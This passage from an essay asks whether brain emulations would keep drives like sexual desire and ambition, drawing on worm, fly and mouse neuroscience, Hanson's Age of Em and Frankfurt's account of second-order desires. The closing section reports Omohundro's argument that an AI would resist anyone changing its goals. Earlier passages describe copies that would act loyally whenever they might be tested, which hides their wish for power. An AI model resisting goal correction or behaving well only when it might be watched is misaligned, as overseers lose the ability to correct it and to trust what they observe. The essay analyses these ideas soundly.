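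Randi and colleagues then searched for other pairs that relied entirely on this kind of signal. Of the 1,314 pairs with a firmly established connection in normal worms, 53 reliably had none in the mutants. That is only 4 per cent, but it is a minimum, because pairs that used both synapses and neuropeptides would not have counted. The mutants' signals also matched the wiring somewhat better than normal worms' signals did, but still not well. Leaving out neuropeptides therefore caused some of the simulation's errors, but there were probably other causes too.

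In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) tried to map these signals for the whole worm. They combined laboratory tests of which neuropeptides activate which receptors with data on which neurons make each of them. They counted two neurons as connected if one makes a neuropeptide, the other has its receptor, and the two lie close enough together. On their more cautious assumption about distance, 34 per cent of all possible connections exist, compared with 2.5 per cent for synapses. The worm's 302 neurons have 302 × 301 = 90,902 possible one-way connections, so these percentages amount to roughly 31,000 neuropeptide connections and 2,300 synaptic ones. Only about 5 per cent of the neuropeptide connections run between neurons that also share a synapse.

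Most of those 31,000 connections are inferred from chemistry, and many may rarely carry a signal. The neurons in the worm's pharynx, the muscular tube it feeds with, have almost no synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. But in the neuropeptide map, every type of pharyngeal neuron gets at least 90 per cent of its incoming connections from outside the pharynx. Somebody who had only the wiring diagram might conclude that the pharynx works more or less by itself.

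### The same wiring, hungry or full

Marta's hunger changes over lunch, while her connectome stays practically the same. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the wiring is part of the rule f, and her current hunger and sexual desire are part of the state x. A map of f alone therefore doesn't specify whether she is hungry or in the mood for sex.

The wiring is only part of f. As Randi and colleagues explain, neuromodulators can strengthen or weaken connections, or switch on some of the circuits that the wiring makes possible and leave others idle. Researchers have studied this closely in the small group of neurons that controls a crab's stomach. The same connections can therefore produce different behaviour depending on the chemicals around them, and an electron microscope mainly shows the shapes of neurons rather than those chemicals.

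Worms may be an extreme case. Neuropeptides travel by diffusion, which works well over a fraction of a millimetre, and Randi and colleagues note that in a mammal's much larger brain the signals may be slower, weaker or more local. But Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that most if not all neurons in the mouse cortex make several neuropeptides and several receptors for them. The worm has about 150 genes for such receptors, similar to the number in humans. Marta's drives very likely use this system, since in other animals it helps control feeding, sleep, arousal and reproduction.

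### A fly that is never full

Considering how badly the wiring predicted the worm's signals, a model of a fly's brain built from wiring works surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons, using a connectome with more than 50 million synapses. Every neuron in the model follows the same rule:

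dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the recent input from other neurons. When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. An inhibitory neuron lowers g by the same amount. The input then fades over about 5 milliseconds. A neuron fires and resets when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. The 0.275 millivolts is the only free parameter. The rest came from earlier work on flies, from the connectome, and from predictions of which transmitter each neuron uses.

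The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with. With the real wiring, strong sugar signals made the motor neuron fire in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the wiring.

They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did, as did four of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but guessing that none would make the fly extend its proboscis would have been right about 92, or 87 per cent. Altogether, 91 per cent of 164 predictions held up, or 84 per cent without this experiment. Perhaps the most impressive success concerned a group of taste neurons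 that researchers had thought attracted flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and in living flies they did.

The model's failures matter more for an emulation's drives. It failed to predict that flies need a type of neuron called Usnea to start eating. Disabling a gene for processing neuropeptides in these neurons had much the same effect as silencing them, so Usnea probably works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out the fly's internal state and assumes that every neuron is silent until stimulated.

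In a living fly, hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons, and thirst affects the water-sensing ones. The model has neither hunger nor thirst, so the experimenter decides how strongly these neurons fire. The experimenter could imitate a hungry fly by choosing a higher firing rate for the sugar-sensing neurons, but would then be supplying the hunger. The model reproduces a good part of what a fly does when it tastes sugar, but not what makes it want sugar more at some times than at others.

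### The wiring of courtship

That model was built from a female fly's connectome, so even a perfect simulation of it couldn't have courted like a male. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the 166,691 neurons of a male's brain and nerve cord. They found 7,205 types of neuron that look the same in both sexes, 114 that differ in shape, 262 that only males have and 69 that only females have. The neurons that differ in shape or exist only in males make up 4.8 per cent of the male central brain. Including neurons that look the same but connect differently raises the share to about 18 per cent.

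A small difference in wiring can make male and female flies respond differently to the same song. A male courts by vibrating a wing to make the song, and both sexes have neurons called vpoEN that respond to it. In a female, they excite neurons that open her vaginal plate so that the male can mate with her. Males don't have the neurons that open the plate. Their vpoEN neurons connect instead to P1, a group of male-only neurons that promotes both courtship and aggression, so a male who hears a rival's song can become aroused or aggressive.

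Wiring matters for sexual behaviour, and a careless scan that lost the P1 neurons might remove a fly's courtship and some of its fighting. But another type of neuron has a different spontaneous firing rate in males and females, even though Berg and colleagues found no difference in its wiring in the same map. A model that sets every spontaneous rate to zero, as the feeding model does, would erase this difference.

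### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, grooms itself and eats banana, next to a flickering picture of a fly's brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company claimed to have connected a brain of over 125,000 neurons to a simulated body.

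*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an independent assessment, explains how the demonstration works. Eon combined the brain model by Shiu and colleagues with an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gets dust on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model and runs the model for 15 milliseconds. It then converts the activity of a few neurons, hand-picked by Eon's team, into a command such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom". The simulated body's ready-made controllers carry out the command. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord would control these movements, and the demonstration includes none of them.

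The assessment points out that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the whole brain model and produce a very similar video. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, a charity that works on brain emulation, adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn almost any input into something that looks like behaviour, so even a random number generator might pass for a fly. The foundation wants researchers to compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living brain.

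Eon was more careful in its technical post than in its publicity. It acknowledged that its team had chosen some of the connections between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily, and that the work doesn't prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Andregg has since argued that uploading comes in degrees. It probably does, but by that standard the brain model was already a partial upload before Eon attached a body to it.

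The demonstration is weak evidence about drives in particular. A virtual fly that walks to a banana and eats it looks as though it wants the banana, just as a model of Marta's diary can sound as though it wants to win. One test would be to let the virtual fly eat without limit. A living fly stops when it is full, but the brain model has nothing in it that could become full.

### Desire in a male mouse

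Mice have a better-understood circuit for sexual motivation. Bayless, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *A neural circuit for male sexual behavior and reward*, report a circuit that is necessary and sufficient for male mating. It starts in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region closely connected with the amygdala. Certain neurons in this nucleus respond when a male recognises a stranger as female. They release substance P, a neuropeptide, onto neurons in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus that have receptors for it. The preoptic neurons connect to regions that control movement and pleasure.

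Goldman (2023), in *Stanford Medicine scientists locate key brain circuit*, reports that silencing the preoptic neurons in this circuit stopped males from mating, with no other noticeable effects. When the researchers activated the same neurons directly, males tried to mate even with inanimate objects. These mice normally need five days to recover after ejaculating, but with the neurons active they resumed mating within about a second. Davis (2023), in *A neural circuit for male sexual behavior and reward*, a thesis by one of the researchers, reports that activating the neurons also releases a lot of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system.

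The timing matters for copying this circuit. When the researchers stimulated the neurons that release substance P, activity in the preoptic neurons built up over about 90 seconds, and mating followed 10 to 15 minutes later. In a model like the fly's, where each input fades within milliseconds, this slow build-up probably wouldn't happen. An emulated mouse might have every synapse in the right place and recognise a female, but never try to mate with her.

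Goldman may be overstating the circuit's role in calling it the seat of male libido. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, damage to the preoptic area in rodents stops copulation, but the males investigate females as much as before. Damage to the bed nucleus reduces both copulation and investigation. Sniffing a female is an imperfect measure of desire, but its persistence after preoptic damage suggests that some of what we would call wanting lies outside the preoptic neurons.

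Signals from the body have a similarly specific effect. In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, researchers silenced neurons in male mice, in a region between the spinal cord and the hypothalamus that helps relay sensation from the genitals. These males sang to females and investigated them about as much as untreated males did. But only one of the seven tried to mount and none penetrated, while all the untreated males did both. This fits evidence from people with spinal injuries, who often still feel desire after losing sensation.

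The results also bear on dominance, at least in the form of fighting. Activating the preoptic neurons had no direct effect on aggression, but *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* notes that inhibiting the substance P neurons in the bed nucleus greatly reduced both mating and aggression. A copying error could therefore remove sexual behaviour alone or aggression as well, depending on where in the circuit it occurred.

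### From mice to Marta

All of those experiments were on males, and the same laboratory is still looking for the equivalent circuits in females. Some differences are already apparent. *Post-ejaculatory inhibition of female sexual drive via heterogeneous neuronal ensembles* identifies preoptic neurons in female mice that reduce sexual motivation after mating. If Marta had similar neurons and the builders of her copy missed them, the copy would want more sex than she did. *Neural and Hormonal Control of Sexual Behavior* reports that female rats find sex most rewarding, and release the most dopamine, when they can retreat and set the pace. A test that didn't let Marta's emulation do the same could badly underestimate its desire.

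The hypothalamus probably has the same central role in people, because it is old and evolution has changed it relatively little. Nirao Shah, who led the mouse research, thinks it very likely that humans have similar neurons, but nobody has identified them. Neurons in both regions of the mouse circuit have oestrogen receptors, so hormones can act on the cells that respond to a mate. In male rats, according to *Brain Nuclei in the Regulation of Sexual Behavior*, testosterone is the main regulator of the early phase of sexual behaviour, when the animal seeks a partner.

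Learning then changes the brain systems involved in desire. *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference* describes how sexual experience increases the number of receptors for oxytocin, a neuropeptide involved in bonding, in some brain regions and makes dopamine release more sensitive. Marta's experiences with past partners have presumably changed her brain in similar ways, and a scan that recorded her synapses but not her receptors would miss some of those changes. Nobody is born wanting to win an appeal, so her ambition must depend on learning at least as much as her sexual desire does.

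We can learn much less about ambition than about sex from animal models. Flies and mice fight, and fighting is related to dominance, but as far as anyone knows, flies don't seek admiration from other flies. To understand prestige, we have to rely on human evidence and on guesses about which general systems, such as dopamine, it shares with other rewards.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson argued that builders could copy a brain without understanding it, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works. They would need a good enough model of each small part and of how the parts affect each other. But he warned that models that weren't quite good enough might "fail on important details like hormonal regulation of emotions", and that the resulting copies would probably go crazy or attempt suicide.

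The worm and mouse findings support Hanson's worry about missing chemistry, but they don't undermine his basic plan, because a drifting neuropeptide is still a local physical process that someone could model. His prediction of madness is more doubtful. Men who lost their hormones in experiments mostly lost desire, and only a small minority became depressed, so a listless copy seems at least as likely as a desperate one. Hanson may still be right about copies with worse faults, since no patient has lost all of their neuromodulators and then described the experience.

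Making such a copy of a person is a long way off. Checking the male fly's connectome by hand took about 44 person-years. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 516,000 times as many, so checking it at the same rate would take some 23 million person-years. Software is reducing the need for this work, but Januszewski and Jain (2026) still say in *A connectomics milestone* that mapping a human brain is not yet possible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation. Their report deliberately leaves aside whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality.

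### A checklist for Marta's builders

The table lists seven things a copy of Marta would need, the likely effect of leaving each one out, and a way to detect the omission. The predictions about sexual desire are based on the animal and human evidence, while most of those about status-seeking are educated guesses. Every test works only if the builders also tested Marta before the scan.

| Left out | Effect on sexual desire | Effect on status-seeking | Test |
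|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Attractive people may leave the copy cold, because the cue doesn't reach the right circuit | The copy may not notice or care who outranks it | Show it people whom Marta rated for attractiveness and rank, and compare the ratings |
| Synapse strengths | Desire remains, but Marta's particular tastes are gone | It still competes, but no harder against her brother than against a stranger | Ask it to choose between partners and between rivals whom Marta had already ranked |
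| Receptor types | Hormones and neuropeptides are present but have little or no effect | Praise may feel flat, or far too good | Change the simulated hormone levels and see whether desire follows; measure how hard it works for praise |
| Modulators | Interest doesn't build up, or doesn't subside after sex | It knows that it has lost but doesn't try any harder | Measure how much effort it makes for a date or a win, before and after it gets one |
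| Hormone levels | Desire fades over several weeks | Probably little change | Repeat the same questions about desire and fantasies for at least two months |
| Body signals | Interest may survive, with weaker arousal and orgasm | Ambition remains, and may take over the evenings if the copy never tires | Measure interest and arousal separately; record when it stops work |
| Learning rules | Old tastes persist, and it can't acquire new ones | It goes on chasing courtroom wins in a place without courts | Reward a new activity, stop rewarding an old one, and see whether its choices change |

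Several of these omissions could produce the same symptom. If the copy showed no interest in sex, the builders could check whether it also made less effort to win arguments, hear good music or get a simulated dessert. *CaMKIIa+ neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis* found that one group of neurons affects how quickly male rats pursue both sex and sugar, so different rewards share some machinery. A loss of interest in everything would point to dopamine or another widespread modulator. If only sex had lost its appeal, the hormones, their receptors or the preoptic neurons would be more likely causes.

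The builders could then restore one thing at a time. They might set the hormones to Marta's usual levels, wait six weeks, and look next at the receptors if nothing changed. They should also measure desire separately from sex. *Dopamine, Erectile Function and Male Sexual Behavior* reports that dopamine rises in male rats when they can see a receptive female but can't reach her, and rises further during sex. The builders could similarly measure an emulation's response to somebody attractive before any sexual contact, which would detect desire even in a copy that had no simulated body.

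The builders could also look inside the model, as the Carboncopies Foundation recommends, and read the activity of every simulated neuron. But they would struggle to find anything to compare it with, because no existing method could have recorded every neuron in Marta's hypothalamus while she was alive. To check human motives, they would have to rely heavily on the copy's behaviour and on what it told them. A copy that still hated to lose would presumably want to pass the tests. That would suggest its ambition had survived, but it would also make its answers about everything else harder to trust.

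## Robin Hanson's economy of emulated workers

The people who built Marta's copy would want to know whether it resembled her. An employer would mainly want to know whether it earned more than it cost to run. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, works out what society might look like if employers could copy workers as easily as software. Seth Baum, whose academic review Hanson quotes in *Baum on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, calls the book "by far the most detailed description of the em world available". ("Em" is Hanson's word for an emulation.)

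Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap, then applies standard findings from economics, psychology and other fields to a world full of them. He guesses that they will arrive within roughly a century. He also assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to usefully redesign one, beyond a limited set of small changes he calls tweaks. His conclusions depend heavily on this second assumption, because if engineers could rebuild minds freely, we could infer much less about emulations from what people are like now.

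### Wages near the cost of hardware

Emulations don't need food, but somebody has to pay for their hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emulated lawyer costs $2 an hour to run and clients pay $80 an hour for one. Anybody who can run another copy of a good lawyer makes $78 an hour. Each new copy competes for clients and lowers the price, and copying stays profitable until the price is just above $2. Competition among human lawyers doesn't lower fees this way because a new lawyer takes about 25 years to raise and educate.

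Hanson thinks that scanning about a thousand people and finding a thousand useful tweaks would be enough to bring almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* puts the number of scanned people at a few hundred to a thousand, with possibly billions or trillions of copies of each.

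These workers would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and might work 12 hours of every day they experienced. According to the book's *Introduction*, a typical emulation would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so the period Hanson describes might last a year or two by the calendar but feel like millennia to the emulations.

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, and he expects the people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, which he puts at ages 40 to 50. Marta is about the right age, but to be chosen she would also have to be better than nearly every other lawyer alive.

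### Why Hanson keeps sex in the scenario

Hanson shares a premise with the vanishing argument: emulations reproduce by copying, so they don't need sex to have descendants. Sex also takes time and attention away from work, and emulations earn barely enough to pay for their hardware. They may therefore try to suppress sexual desire with a tweak that acts like castration. The effect might be temporary, and an emulation might even be able to switch it on and off.

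Hanson says castrated men have tended to be less aggressive and better at doing several things at once, which an employer might like. But he also cites research on eunuchs, many of whom wanted to marry and had active sex lives. Even emulations given the equivalent of castration might therefore want sex and partners.

Hanson considers two ways demand for sex could fall further. Somebody might find a tweak that greatly reduced the desire without making anyone worse at their job, and many of the most productive emulations might accept it. Or cheap, vivid simulations of sex and romance might be satisfying enough that hardly anyone wanted a real partner. He thinks both are unlikely, at least early on, because sex and pair bonding are deeply embedded in human nature. He adds that a world of suppressed sexuality is harder to analyse. For the rest of the book he assumes that emulations keep "modestly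 strong desires for sex", though perhaps much weaker than people's now.

Hanson openly chooses the simpler scenario, which is reasonable for a forecaster. But its simplicity isn't evidence about emulations, since a sexless world could happen even if it is hard to analyse. The forecast therefore supports the persistence of sexual desire only as far as the claim about human nature does.

Hanson defends that claim by arguing that complex designs are hard to change. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely, and that the features likely to last longest include those that support social life and those we share with most mammals. Sexual desire fits both descriptions. But he says weaker inclinations for art, sex or parenting are more likely than lost capacities. The brain's complexity makes sexual desire hard to remove, but weakening it may be quite easy. In the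 hormone experiments, one drug reduced healthy men's desire within weeks, and nobody had to understand the brain's sexual circuits. In an emulation, weakening desire might mean changing a single variable.

How hard employers would push for weaker desire depends on how much work they lose to sex. An emulation that spent three hours a week on sex and flirting would use 1.8 per cent of its time (3 out of 168 hours). If those hours came out of its leisure, its employer might gain nothing by getting rid of them. Hanson expects most emulations to be married, because married people are more productive. They could be more productive just because productive people find it easier to attract a spouse. But if marriage does help people work, an employer who abolished desire to save 1.8 per cent of an emulation's time could easily end up worse off.

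On the other hand, a small gain is worth a lot when someone can copy it to every worker. Hanson had predicted in an earlier blog post that future sex would still be "recognizably sex". One reader, commenting on Overcoming Bias, replied that a new mind design that was 10 per cent more productive would justify an astronomical research budget. Another objected that the prediction covered the entire future, which would give our successors unlimited time to find a replacement for sex. The second objection applies much less to *The Age of Em*, which covers only a year or two of calendar time, but the first still applies because emulated researchers would experience that time as millennia.

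Most emulations at any given moment might have no sex anyway, whatever their desires. Hanson expects "spurs" to do much of the work. These are copies made for a task of a few hours, after which they end or retire to a much slower speed. If Marta's emulation makes a spur at nine o'clock to draft a motion and the spur ends at noon, it could have her entire sex drive without ever having occasion to notice it.

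Emulations with longer lives would have more opportunities. They would all have gorgeous virtual bodies, and some would let anyone copy and run them as lovers, so nobody would have to settle for a worse relationship than these. If employers wanted twice as much work from men as from women, each woman could run at half her partner's speed during working hours and speed up to see him. Hanson also suggests that people might replace a lovesick emulation with a version saved before it fell in love, instead of trying to cure it. The saved version wouldn't have the heartbreak but would be just as capable of falling in love.

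The Financial Times reviewer thought some of Hanson's forecasts were old-fashioned, particularly that male emulations would prefer youthful good looks while female ones would prefer wealth and status. In *FT Reviews Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that researchers have found these differences in many cultures. If he's right, emulations would have a sexual reason to seek status in addition to their other reasons. Good looks would also be a poor way to stand out if everyone had them.

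### How emulations would rank each other

Because emulations are copies of people, Hanson mostly assumes that they would want status and "share most of our desires for respect". He is more interested in what would earn them that respect.

Hanson expects speed to be the main marker of status among emulations. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a fast mind is a visible sign of wealth. Bosses would run faster than their staff. Fast emulations would also host meetings, occupy the best central locations, and hear news first, which would let them adopt new fashions before everyone else. Within a meeting, the emulations nearest the centre would have the shortest signal delays and so might seem more powerful.

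Hanson expects emulations' speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart, which would create distinct classes. Paying for extra speed on a special afternoon wouldn't raise Marta's status much. Hanson thinks other emulations would still judge her by her usual speed, or by her clan's, just as people in a village still see a visitor from New York as a New Yorker.

Running slowly would be embarrassing partly because it resembles death. If the whole era lasts two years, an emulation running at a millionth of human speed experiences about one minute of it, and a war or collapse could easily come before it finished a sentence. Retired emulations would have low status both because they ran slowly and because they had retired when they could no longer compete with younger workers. A few slow emulations might still earn respect by taking a long view and managing other people's capital.

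Biological humans would be slow, bad at most jobs and far from the cities, so emulations would look down on them too. But humans would be rich. Reviewing the book on Econlib, an economics website, Bryan Caplan points out that they would own so much of this economy that it's odd to call them marginal. Wealth is one of Hanson's markers of rank, so it should count in their favour. Hanson expects emulations to feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. That makes sense if respect means prestige, since people don't usually admire someone for inheriting wealth.

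Emulations would want respect but do less to get it. People today spend a lot on clothes, cars and degrees partly to impress others. Hanson thinks emulations would be too poor to spend as much this way and would know each other too well to be impressed by it. He also thinks poverty would hurt less when almost everyone is poor, which fits the surveys on relative income.

Emulated workers could compete with copies of themselves, which nobody has experienced. If an employer chose to copy Marta, there might be a billion copies of her, all of whom hate to lose. Hanson expects clans of copies to discourage their members from arguing and competing with each other, and to send only one member to any social occasion, and Marta's clan would probably need to do both.

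Most of this is a forecast about the signs of status, and its details could be wrong without affecting whether emulations want status. The book offers little evidence that they would, because Hanson infers this from the assumption that emulations are faithful copies of people. Whether that assumption is enough to support the conclusion depends on which people employers copy.

### Would owners copy the most docile people?

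Hanson constantly reasons that if people do something in a certain situation, emulations of them would too. In his Econlib review, Caplan argues that this doesn't work for a tiny, hand-picked group. He expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who never complain, rather than typical ones. Most of the details Hanson predicts would then be roughly the opposite of what happened.

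In a later post on Econlib (2016), Caplan says that owners could find the best workers by making a few dozen copies of someone, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and seeing what they achieved. Owners would then know how much every other copy could do, and could threaten it with terrible pain if it did less. He expects owners to breed emulations for docility, as farmers have bred animals. *Robin's Turing Test*, another post, on Bet On It, explains that this would save money because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening docile slaves into obedience.

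When employers scan a person's brain, that person becomes the founder of a line of copies. If all the founders were humble people with little private life, the emulations might care much less about rank and sex than people in general do, even if every copy were perfect.

Hanson has published several replies. In one, *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than workers today, but says that comparing them with people would still be useful. Submissiveness and working hours have already varied a lot among people. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week, and we can still understand them by comparing them with ourselves.

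He also argues that docile people would not be the best workers. He says the right comparison is with the few hundred most productive people in the world now, and that threats of pain don't motivate them. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, he notes that he and Caplan agree on the key point, that competition would favour whatever combination of people, tweaks and training produced the most work per minute of experience. He searched productivity research for the book and found no claim that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. He challenges Caplan to name some.

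In a third reply, *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias argues that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment for their copies or die against their will. This makes mass slavery at the start less likely but doesn't rule it out, because volunteers could be wrong about how their copies would be treated. It also doesn't show that the volunteers would be proud or ambitious.

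The two economists tried to measure their disagreement. Caplan first said that at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong if owners copied robot-like people and enslaved them. After checking a sample of pages, he lowered this to 80 per cent. Hanson set aside a few of Caplan's judgements and counted 12 disagreements in the remaining 19, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's view that emulations would be robot-like. The sample is too small for the percentages to be reliable, but it shows how much of the forecast depends on what kind of people are copied.

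Hanson has the stronger argument about extreme docility. In his scenario, emulations work as lawyers, managers and engineers, and a lawyer who never disagreed with anyone would be useless in court. But his evidence from today's most productive people has a weakness, because those people had to compete for their positions, and wanting a top job helps a person get it. Hanson's comparison group would exclude an equally able lawyer who never asked for a promotion, but Caplan's trial with a few dozen copies could find her.

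The emulations Caplan describes would also keep more of the desire for status than he seems to notice. According to Hanson, Caplan thinks that only disappointing their masters would upset them, which means they would still care a great deal about someone's good opinion. Selecting for docility should reduce the wish to dominate people, but it might preserve or even strengthen the wish for praise, since a person who badly wants approval is easy to manage.

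### How selection works on a thousand founders

The choice of founders could matter a lot. Suppose employers pick the 1,000 most productive of the world's 8 billion people, or one in 8 million. If productivity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the least productive founder is about 5.2 standard deviations above the human average, and the founders' own average is about 5.3.

Suppose that interest in status correlates at −0.2 with productivity, so that more productive people tend to care slightly less about rank. If the two traits together follow a normal distribution, the founders' average interest in status is −0.2 × 5.3, or about 1.1 standard deviations below the human average. About 86 per cent of people would care more about status than a typical founder would.

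Such a weak correlation would hardly be noticeable in ordinary hiring. A firm that hired the more productive half of its applicants would get staff 0.8 standard deviations above average in productivity and only 0.16 below average in interest in status. The founders' interest in status is nearly seven times as far below average because the selection is so extreme.

The founders would still differ in how much they cared about status, because a correlation of −0.2 leaves most of that variation unexplained. About 140 of the 1,000 would care more about status than the average person. Selection after copying begins would then determine whether the copies of these founders became more or less common.

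The correlation of −0.2 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. A value of +0.2 would reverse the result and make the founders much keener on status than most people. The assumption of normality is also doubtful this far from the average. Even if researchers measured the correlation precisely among ordinary workers, it might be quite different among people who are one in 8 million.

Status-seeking could correlate positively or negatively with productivity. Billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions seem to like winning, which suggests a positive correlation, though competition for their positions may have selected for ambition as well as ability. But Hanson also expects productive people to be agreeable, and agreeable people may be less inclined to fight for rank. Even if employers don't care about status-seeking, selection this strong could change it a great deal by accident.

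The same reasoning applies to sexual desire. If people with strong sex drives were even slightly less productive than others, a thousand founders chosen only for their work would have noticeably weaker sex drives than average, and if such people were slightly more productive, the founders would have stronger ones. Hanson assumes modest desire, which fits a workforce where strong sex drives reduce productivity, but he bases this on tweaks to emulated minds and the history of eunuchs, not on any measurement of how desire relates to productivity.

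### Who approves of uploading?

Employers can choose only from people who agree to be scanned, unless they are willing to kill people to get their brains. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) examined whether uploading appeals especially to callous and selfish people. If it does, the pool of possible founders could be unusual even before employers choose from it.

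The researchers recruited 1,043 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 1,007 after excluding those who failed attention checks, weren't native English speakers or finished too quickly. Participants answered questionnaires about their personality, what disgusts them, and whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. They then read a story in which a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's workings to a computer. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants rated statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion".

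Approval correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a tendency towards calculating self-interest and manipulation. This accounts for only about 3 per cent of the differences in approval, although Laakasuo and colleagues describe the link as strong in their statistical model. Before collecting the data, they had predicted a link with psychopathy, but it was weak, with a correlation of 0.15, and depended on how they set up the model. The analysis of Machiavellianism was exploratory, so it needs repeating on a new sample.

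The third personality trait, narcissism, had practically no correlation with approval of uploading in this sample (−0.01). This matters more for status-seeking than the headline result does, because the narcissism scale comes closer to measuring a wish for admiration than the other two scales do. Its items include whether others see the respondent as a natural leader and whether the respondent hates being the centre of attention. If Machiavellian people did volunteer more often, the founders might be somewhat more interested in controlling others without being more eager for praise.

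The study's strongest correlation was with sexual disgust, at −0.32. People who were more disgusted by things like hearing two strangers have sex were less likely to approve of the scientist's upload. Volunteers might therefore be a little less squeamish about sex than average, though that doesn't mean they would have stronger sex drives.

If only the most approving tenth of people volunteered, and the traits followed normal distributions, the volunteers would be roughly 0.3 standard deviations above average in Machiavellianism. An employer's choice among them could easily matter more, because the employer would pick a thousand people out of hundreds of millions.

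But someone could think that the scientist in the story did nothing wrong and still refuse to let a laboratory destroy their own brain for a job at subsistence wages. Prolific users are also probably more curious and open-minded than most people, and very few of them can be among the world's most productive workers.

Employers might reject manipulative volunteers. Hanson expects clans to be legally liable for what their members do, so a clan with a reputation for scheming would be expensive to employ. But a Machiavellian volunteer would be good at seeming loyal during a trial, so employers might test copies in simulations that the copies couldn't tell apart from real life. Hanson thinks emulations would then behave loyally whenever something unusual happened, in case it was a test. An employer could therefore watch a clan for years without finding out how much its members wanted power.

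## An emulation that can change its own desires

In Hanson's forecast, employers largely decide which motives the workforce has. Suppose instead that Marta's emulation owns its hardware, that the copying lost nothing, and that the builders gave it a control panel with a slider for each drive. It could turn its sexual desire, envy or ambition down to zero within a second. It would start the first day wanting everything Marta wanted, but by evening it might have decided to remove some of those desires.

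### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as smoke, from second-order desires, which are desires about first-order desires. A smoker who wishes that cigarettes had no appeal has a second-order desire. Lecture notes from Pomona College discuss Frankfurt's example of a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand them. The doctor doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug, so his wish is not what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move one to act.

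Frankfurt also describes addicts who have the same craving but different attitudes to it. An unwilling addict wants the craving to lose its hold on him. A willing addict is delighted with it. A "wanton" addict has never considered whether he wants it, and Frankfurt puts animals and small children in the same category.

If we gave these addicts Marta's control panel, the unwilling one would turn the craving off, the willing one would leave it on, and the wanton would see no reason to use the panel. So we can't predict whether an emulation would keep a drive just from how strong the drive is. Like the unwilling addict, Marta wants to be rid of her envy of the rival who beat her in March, but she probably wants to keep her desire to win cases, as the willing addict would.

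The philosopher Scanlon notes that the willing addict lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. He would have that desire even if he hated it. But if Marta's emulation could switch off its ambition with a slider and didn't, its ambition would match its wishes by more than coincidence, because it would be ambitious partly by choice.

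Second-order desires are not always better than the desires they are about. Someone who grew up ashamed of sex might delete a harmless desire and feel relieved, when the problem was the shame. An emulation could also resolve a conflict by removing either side of it. Marta enjoys flattery and thinks less of herself for it, and her emulation could use the panel equally well to remove the enjoyment or the embarrassment.

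### Why an agent might refuse to change its goals

A well-known argument holds that an intelligent agent would not change its own goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes this argument about advanced AI systems with a utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each possible outcome is. Such an agent takes whatever action leads to the highest score. If it changed its goals, its later self would work towards different outcomes, which would usually be worse by its present score. So it keeps its present goals and tries to stop anyone else from changing them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

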